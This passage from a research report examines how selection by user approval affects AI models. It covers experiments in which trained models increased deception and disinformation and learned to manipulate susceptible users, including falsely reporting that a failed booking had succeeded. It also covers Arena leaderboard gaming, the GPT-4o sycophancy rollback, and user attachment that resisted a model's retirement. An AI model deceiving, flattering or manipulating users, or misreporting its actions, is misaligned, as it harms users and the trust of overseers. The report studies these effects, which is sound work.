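How far votes could change the average also depends on how much the available assistants differ. The final versions of Yang and colleagues' three families scored between 91.7% and 93.5% on the opinion test, so reallocating processors among them would leave the average almost unchanged. But the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested without profiles ranged from 0.2% to 48% inappropriate agreement. Voting on models like these could make sycophancy much more common or much rarer, depending on which ones users preferred overall.

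## Simulated competition for users, votes and sales

Simulations can show how votes would change the next generation of models, while voting records only show which answers people preferred. In a simulation, researchers can train a model on its winning answers and test it again within hours. To do this cheaply, they usually have another AI model play the customers or users who vote. Other simulations have no voters, and the assistants that spread are those that earn the most.

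### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

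The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Each character commented on both and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. The prompts didn't ask the characters to check the messages against the source.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most characters had chosen. Text feedback also trained the model to predict the characters' comments. Each model went through 1,024 training examples once, so the experiment covered one round of selection rather than many generations.

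To detect misconduct, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. It flagged sales pitches that promoted or excused what US law would probably treat as an unfair or deceptive practice. It counted messages as "disinformation" if they contained numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the source. Other questions covered encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts and populist phrases such as "take back". The researchers labelled 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 88.

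The question about numbers can catch serious errors, such as a post that changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. But it misses falsehoods that contain no numbers. El and Zou also count populist language as misconduct, although they accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

### How much misconduct increased

The study's summary reports 6.3% more sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more social media engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The sales, vote and engagement gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, so 6.3% more sales means winning 56.3% of the time. The social media figures come from a single trained model, but the sales figures combine two versions of Llama, and the election figures combine Llama's votes with Qwen's disinformation.

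The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged. The last column gives the gain in win rate after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback.

| Behaviour | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Gains in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +0.1, +0.5 |
| Deceptive sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +6.3, +5.9 |
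| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +2.4, +3.0 |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +4.2, +4.9 |
| Populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +2.4, +3.0 |
| Populist language | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +4.2, +4.9 |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +5.4, +7.5 |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | +2.8, +2.4 |
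| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +5.4, +7.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +2.8, +2.4 |

Deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in a test set of 1,024. Disinformation rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer unsupported numbers, so competing for likes doesn't always make a model less accurate.

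The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and deceptive pitches again increased for both models under both methods, but on average, unsupported numbers in campaign statements didn't increase and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The 188.6% increase shrank to 77.4%.

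The repeat also shows how much the rates vary by chance. Unsupported numbers appeared in 1.66% of the untrained Qwen model's posts in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, although the untrained model had learned nothing from either audience. With that much variation, an increase of three pitches in 1,024 is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger for deceptive pitches and populist language in general, which increased in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. It is also stronger for Qwen's posts after text feedback, where unsupported numbers appeared in 4.79% with both audiences.

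Unsupported numbers can't explain most of Qwen's success on social media. If every post flagged for them had won and the others had won half the time, the trained model would have won 52.4% of contests instead of 57.5%. Unless falsehoods without numbers made up the difference, most of the extra wins came from harmless changes, and the invented numbers spread alongside them. A developer who filtered out the invented numbers might keep most of the gain.

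El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. The test shows that the training made pitches more persuasive to real people, but it doesn't show that people reward deception, because GPT-4o had flagged fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches, so probably only one or two of the 49 were deceptive.

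Suppose a computing centre initially gave equal shares of its processors to the original Qwen model and the text-feedback version, and voters preferred the text-feedback version's posts 57.5 to 42.5. Under the replicator rule, the text-feedback version would have 95% of the processors after ten rounds. The average rate of unsupported numbers would rise from 3.2% to 4.6%, and reallocation alone could not raise it above 4.8%. It could go higher only if developers trained new versions on the winning posts.

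### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), did train a model repeatedly on approval. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

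In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The model also learned to leave out the risks when users were considering something harmful, and to agree with political opinions however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

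The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward this behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real people would. They therefore made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

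Average scores would hardly reveal this. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users did no worse than the original. Manipulation would also spread slowly under a pooled vote. Suppose two assistants are otherwise equally popular, but the susceptible 2% all prefer the manipulative one. It wins 51 to 49, and after 20 rounds of reallocation its share has risen from 50% to only 69%. Training can lead a model to exploit the same weakness much faster because it rewards the model separately for its answers to susceptible users.

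Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the manipulation, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another AI model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

El and Zou's later experiment found milder misconduct under more ordinary conditions. They didn't set up their audience to reward deception, and they told the models to stick to the facts. But unlike an assistant that remembers its users, these models wrote each message for the whole audience and couldn't treat susceptible people differently.

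### Are simulated audiences easier to fool?

Real users can look things up, and El and Zou suggest that people might penalise invented facts that their simulated audience accepted. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) provides direct evidence that simulated users are too generous. It compared 451 people with 31 AI models playing users in the same tasks, and the models gave more positive feedback than the people did on all eight qualities they rated. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

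This generosity matters less when the audience chooses between two messages, because equal generosity toward both doesn't change which one wins. It matters more for thumbs-up ratings like those in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where a model can earn approval for an answer a person would have rejected.

Simulated users are also more alike than people are. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that role-playing models are predictable and cooperative. A phrase that persuades GPT-4o-mini as one character may well persuade it as the other 19. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites research that found tests with simulated users hide differences between demographic groups, so these tests might miss a trick that works on teenagers but not on their parents.

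Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback also led models to mislead real annotators about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier to manipulate than annotators because a model usually has more information about its users.

It is also unclear how well small models represent larger ones. El and Zou's main models have 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A more capable model might find honest ways to please people that a small one can't, but it might also deceive them more skilfully. El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini for sales and social media, but report only its win rates, not its misconduct.

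### Users who copy one another's assistants

An assistant can also spread because people see it working well for someone else. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each had an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each assistant followed either a "selfish" instruction to put its user first or a "collective" one to put the group first. The models wrote strategies in advance and turned them into code, which then played the games.

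In the public goods game, each assistant either keeps one unit or contributes it. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the group. A contributor gets back half a unit from its own contribution in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 units if at least half of the group contributes. In the third game, assistants harvest a shared resource that runs out if they take too much.

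After each generation, every user compared results with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and instruction. A better result made copying slightly more likely. The chance of copying was 50% if the results were equal and 52.5% if the other user did better by a tenth of the possible range. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. A welfare score of 0% is the lowest total the group could earn, and 100% is the highest.

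| Game | Group size | Most common assistants | All collective assistants | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Selfish Gemini 27%, selfish Claude 24% | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | Selfish GPT 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Selfish GPT 38%, selfish Claude 31% | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Selfish GPT 80% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | Collective Gemini 43%, selfish Gemini 41% | 56% | 91% |
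| Shared resource | 64 | Selfish Claude 38%, selfish GPT 29% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups probably protected cooperation because some of them consisted entirely of collective assistants by chance. These groups did well, and other users copied them. If half of all users have a collective assistant, this happens in one of every 16 groups of four, but almost never in a group of 64.

Users in this simulation make everyone poorer without anyone being deceived. They correctly see that someone else's assistant earned more, and they copy it. Allocating resources by approval could have the same effect if people rate an assistant only by what it does for them. For example, an assistant that reserves several medical appointments in case its user needs one might get excellent ratings while making it harder for others to see a doctor.

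Willis and colleagues say their results show where selection tends to lead and are not a forecast. The simulated users have no brand loyalty, can switch freely and care only about payoffs.

### When stronger selection makes groups fail

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied selection among five existing models in a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the final total is below the target of 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. The group reaches the target exactly if everyone contributes 2 units per round.

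Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed 2. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If one player does this and the other five contribute their full share, the pool reaches only 118 and the whole group misses the target.

The researchers measured what the models earned in thousands of games, then calculated what would happen if players tended to copy those with higher payoffs. The models themselves didn't change, so this is a form of reallocation. The table shows the results for a 90% risk of catastrophe. A model's weight is the long-run fraction of time that the whole population uses it. Success is how often a group of six reaches the target.

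| Strength of selection | Qwen3-235B's weight, population of 6 | Success, population of 6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's weight, population of 30 | Success, population of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random model) | 20% | 76% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 67% | 79% | 96% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the population of six, the average payoff fell from 12.0 units with a random model to 2.2 under the strongest selection. The least generous model won because it did better than the players it harmed. With one Qwen player and five Gemini players, Qwen earned 9.5 units on average and each Gemini player earned 9.2, so players tend to copy Qwen if those six are the whole population.

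In a population of 30, most Gemini players are in groups without the Qwen player, where they earn 20 units each. Gemini's average is then about 18, so players tend to copy Gemini instead. At 50% and 90% risk, the result switched in Gemini's favour once the population reached seven or eight players, but at 10% risk, Qwen took over in the larger population too.

Strong selection can therefore favour a damaging model if the damage affects its rivals as much as the model itself, or a helpful one if the comparison includes groups that the damaging model hasn't affected. Huynh and colleagues caution that Qwen's tendency to skip the last round varied widely with the wording of the prompt, and that removing one of the five models from the comparison could change the winner.

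The last two studies select on payoff and don't measure approval. Willis and colleagues treat a user's payoff as satisfaction, but people might give a friendly assistant good ratings even if it earns them less. In Huynh and colleagues' game, the effect of votes would also depend on who voted. If people rated only their own assistants, the one that skipped the last payment might seem slightly better than the others, but if everyone in the group could see the contributions and rate all six assistants, that assistant might get the worst ratings.

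## What happened when user ratings guided real AI products

User ratings have guided real AI products in at least three ways. Developers use scores from the voting site Arena to choose which models to release and advertise. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The companion app Chai has selected the replies that keep people talking.

All of these companies considered accuracy, safety and cost as well as ratings, and they often changed several things at once. Their record can therefore show which way ratings pushed a product, but seldom how far. The exceptions are a few controlled comparisons that researchers ran inside the products.

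### What a high rank on Arena is worth

A place near the top of Arena's leaderboard is valuable publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the site as hugely influential with the media, the AI industry and researchers. Investors valued the company behind the site at nearly $2 billion in January 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Developers compete closely for first place. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took it on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini took it back the next day.

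Near the end of development, a company usually has several versions of a new model, each better at some tasks than the others. Singh and colleagues point out that a clear lead on a leaderboard can also settle which version the company releases. Voters who each see only a pair of answers are then choosing a product that millions of people may use.

High-scoring models have also had more exposure on Arena. In a reply to the study, Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of its adjustments. By late October, Arena had dropped that example but kept the right to adjust exposure for users' benefit. Showing leading models more often allocates resources by approval on a small scale, and the resource is contests.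 Arena corrects its scores for uneven exposure, but more exposure also brings more data.

### Learning from the voters' questions

A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues analysed about two million contests among 243 models and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, and all 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, a combined 29.7%. On their busiest days in early 2025, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in as many as 34% of contests, while the figure for Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%.

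Past prompts can help a developer prepare for future ones because some are repeated. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% recurred word for word in January. To test how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. An AI judge then compared their answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

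| Training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't improve. Arena fairly objects that no human voted in this test, so it can't show how many places a model would gain on the real leaderboard. MMLU is also a poor test of conversation, and some of the gain may have been real skill at answering the questions people ask. But the experiment makes a feedback loop plausible, in which approval brings exposure, which provides data that helps a model win more approval. A computing centre that gave popular assistants more users would create the same loop unless it shared the data with all developers.

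Most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a developer that had models on Arena and suspected that the site was showing them too rarely. Arena and the study also sometimes counted differently. Arena complained that the study put open models at 8.8% of the data and said the true figure was 40.9%. The published version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together, close to Arena's figure.

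### Picking the best of many scores

In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 unreleased models under false names on Arena. Singh and colleagues found 16 more Meta models on the separate leaderboard for images. They counted ten unreleased models from Google and none from academic labs. Developers could see their models' scores privately and publish only the best.

Publishing only the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some versions score too high by luck and others too low. If 27 versions are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the top score will average two standard deviations above the mean.

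The size of a standard deviation depends on the number of votes. If a model wins about half of its $n$ contests against opponents of known strength, and there are no ties, the standard deviation of its score in Elo points is about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

That is 11 points after 1,000 votes. The table shows how much luck adds, on average, to the best score.

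| Equally good versions tested | Standard deviations above the mean | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

A lead of 22 points normally means winning about 53% of votes. A developer with 27 tries could therefore seem to have a slightly better model than a rival with one try, even though the two models were equally good.

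As a test, Cohere entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. Arena is right that noise can produce such a gap, since the formula predicts an average gap of about 12 points between two identical models with 1,000 votes each. But Cohere is also right, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that noise.

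Versions of a model usually differ in quality too. Cohere entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting adds random error with a standard deviation of 11. The highest score will be about 46 points above the average, of which 35 points are real and 11 are luck. More votes will remove the luck, but the 35 points will remain because voters prefer that version, and it will keep winning 55% of contests against an average one.

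Much of the dispute over the size of the effect comes from mixing gains due to luck with gains due to real differences between models. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models and report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, but about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena answers that the size depends on how much variation the researchers built into the simulation. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 that the formula gives for luck alone. It adds that any larger boost must come from a better model, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

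"Better" here means better liked. Private testing benefits the public if the version voters prefer is also the most accurate, but it selects for chattiness if they prefer the chattiest version.

### Arena's rules since then

Arena denied favouring large companies. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. Cohere itself had tested nine in early 2025. Singh and colleagues had also found that 205 of the 243 models hardly ever appeared in contests any more, although Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena agreed to publish which models it had retired and to label scores more clearly.

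Retiring a model can affect the rankings because the questions users ask change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions, and newer models' scores depend partly on contests against it. In a simulation of four models, Singh and colleagues showed that withdrawing one halfway through a change in the questions could shift the ranks of all four.

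Arena's rules as of late October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. Each test normally continues until the rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If the developer then releases a model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions with 1,000 votes each, 3,000 new votes on the top-rated version would cut the expected inflation of its score from 22 points to between 5 and 6.

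Arena did not adopt two of the study's main recommendations, which were to limit developers to perhaps three private versions at a time and to publish every score permanently. So the rules address the role of luck in scores but still let developers select versions for their ability to win votes. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from their private tests.

### How length, formatting and tone move votes

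Arena's founders have measured some of what developers would be breeding for. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that started the site added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. If model $m$ meets model $m'$, the log-odds that $m$ wins become

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \xi_m - \xi_{m'} + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4.$$

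Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by the sum of their values and then put on a common scale. A 20-word gap therefore counts as a larger difference between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. The coefficients $\gamma$ measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning, and the scores $\xi$ estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched on these features.

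Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If their common scale is standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 56% of the time. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists was higher, at 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists.

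Adjusting for all four features changed the leaderboard considerably:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

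The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had ranked among much larger ones partly because of how their answers looked. If the top ten models had been given processors, both would have received a share under the original ranking, but neither would have under the adjusted one.

But the adjustment may go too far. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate the two. Only an experiment that changed the length of answers while keeping their content the same could do that. The effect of style also varies by task. When Arena found in August 2025 that it was different for answers based on web searches, it stopped adjusting the leaderboard for those answers by default.

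Tone affects user ratings less than raw win rates suggest. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used an AI model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%, but the models that wrote more positively may also have been better models. After adjusting for model strength and formatting, the study found a coefficient of 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference.

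Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted. Voters apparently rewarded answers that gave them what they asked for, so an assistant could win without always being cheerful.

Some voters also reward errors. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so competes with Arena, describes a contest in which the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. The example shows how an answer can win on confidence when the voter doesn't check the arithmetic, but a single contest can't show how often this happens.

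The setting in which people vote can favour some developers. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chats with one model into contests between two. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena corrects its scores for both biases. If a computing centre collected votes during people's conversations, established developers could have a similar advantage over newcomers.

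Arena has since begun to rank AI agents by what happens while people work with them, including whether users download the files an agent makes. But one measure, steerability, originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Arena changed the measure in September 2026 to give credit for being right the first time.

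### Llama 4 and the version made for voters

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In its launch post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta praised the Maverick model's low cost for its performance and cited an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model that emerged from the 27 private tests entered the leaderboard in second place.

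The downloadable model was different from the experimental version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, 2025), though the differences between neighbouring models were often tiny.

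Luck from private testing probably explains only a small part of a 30-place gap. The experimental version was built to win votes, and it was among the models that fell when LMArena adjusted its ranking for style and tone. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder. He explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

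This resembles display, except that the company did it rather than the AI system. Meta earned approval with one model and released another to the public. A computing centre that allocated processors to "Llama 4 Maverick" by its score would have given them to a model that few people had voted for. Under Arena's present rules, a developer who wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they aren't.

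The rule closes that gap, but companies still have an incentive to tune models for votes. Meta could now comply by releasing the version that voters liked, and the public would then get its style. Nobody has shown that this version was worse for users, only that much of its success depended on tuning for votes.

### How a ChatGPT update became too agreeable

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case of a widely used product being trained on user approval. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the details.

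OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed how the model used memory, and added more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

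A small shift in the weight given to each signal can reverse what training rewards. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 75% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.25 points higher overall ($0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 2$). If its weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Training would start to favour flattery even though both signals still gave each answer the same score as before.

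Before the launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's usual automatic tests of ability and behaviour, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users then tried the model, and their votes, side-by-side choices and usage suggested they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

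OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the experts' unease and began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finishing the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use, user feedback and its own checks that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

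Approval had supported the update twice, as a training signal and as a reason to launch. A computing centre that allocated processors based on the same user tests would have given the new version more of them. But user feedback also helped OpenAI see the problem within days. People who give one answer a thumbs-up may miss a pattern that becomes obvious after many answers, or when thousands of users compare notes in public. Ratings collected after a week of use might have warned OpenAI earlier.

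OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no figures from the user tests and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. The case confirms that user approval can get a sycophantic model through testing, but we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from votes.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. It still used approval to help train the GPT-5 router a few months later.

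### Users who fought to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users protested. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the old model as "like a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's way of talking.

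In that notice, dated 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's reason was low use, with only 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Users protested again under the hashtag #keep4o, and some tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

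Approval therefore protected GPT-4o's share for about six months through protest and subscriptions, which give more weight to strong feelings than a vote does. In a pooled vote, someone who would grieve for an assistant counts the same as someone who slightly prefers its rival, so 0.1% of users would have had almost no influence. But with 500 million users, 0.1% is half a million people, enough for a loud protest.

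The 0.1% figure also understates how many people liked the model. After August, free users couldn't choose it and subscribers had to select it in place of the default, so the operator partly caused the low use it cited.

Emotional attachment was only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal bond with the model in 402 (27%). Other users complained that GPT-5 was less creative or that OpenAI had taken away their choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another didn't care whether the new model was smarter. People who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, so the 27% figure describes the protesters and not everyone who preferred GPT-4o.

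*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) puts more weight on attachment and treats the protest as a form of grief. It cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without any planning by the model. If a warm manner makes users attached, and attached users resist replacement, warm models will tend to stay in service longer. Selection would then favour attachment as well as whatever earns high ratings.

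GPT-4o shows that this can happen but can also fail. OpenAI could overrule the protesters because it controlled which models ChatGPT offered. An operator would not have that power under a strict approval rule, though GPT-4o would have kept few processors with such a small following. A model with equally devoted users and a tenth of the market would be much harder to retire.

### Keeping people talking on Chai

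Chai provides the best controlled evidence, because Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to different versions of the app's chatbot. For each message, the chatbot wrote several replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model rated most engaging. This applies the best-of-many method to single replies instead of whole models.

The filter made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention, the proportion of people who came back to the app, by more than 30%. The language model stayed the same, so both effects must have come from the choice of replies. Neither Arena's leaderboard nor OpenAI's accounts can isolate the effect of selection as clearly.

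How much this would change an assistant's share depends on what the operator counts. Suppose a filtered and an unfiltered chatbot start with equal numbers of users, the filtered one keeps 30% more of them, and its conversations are 70% longer. If a centre divides its processors by remaining users, the filtered chatbot gets 57%. If it divides them by total conversation time, and each remaining user starts the same number of conversations, the filtered chatbot gets 69%.

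Retention is better evidence than conversation length that users wanted more. A chatbot could lengthen a conversation by being slow to get to the point, but people who found that annoying would probably not return. Retention doesn't show that users were better off, however, and the researchers didn't measure loneliness, sleep or time with friends, where a companion app may have its main benefits and harms.

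On Chaiverse, where outside developers' chatbots compete for prizes, the top rank is partly luck too. If 5,000 users each give a chatbot one thumbs-up or thumbs-down and about half approve, its approval rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Among 27 equally good chatbots, the winner would score about 1.4 points above the average by chance.

The platform rewards explicit approval, whereas the earlier filter rewarded engagement. The four-week trial of companion chatbots suggests that the two can diverge. Chai is well placed to check this because it can collect both kinds of data from the same users. It could also ask people a month later whether they were glad they had spent the time.

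## Whether approval reduces diversity

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and answered each time that the coffee had filed a police report because it got mugged. That is a lack of diversity within one system. Diversity between systems can disappear separately. If voting gave all of a computing centre's processors to one of ten assistants, the public would lose whatever the other nine did differently, even if the winner's own answers were varied. Keeping all ten would not guarantee diversity either, since they could all tell the same joke.

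### How similar AI answers are

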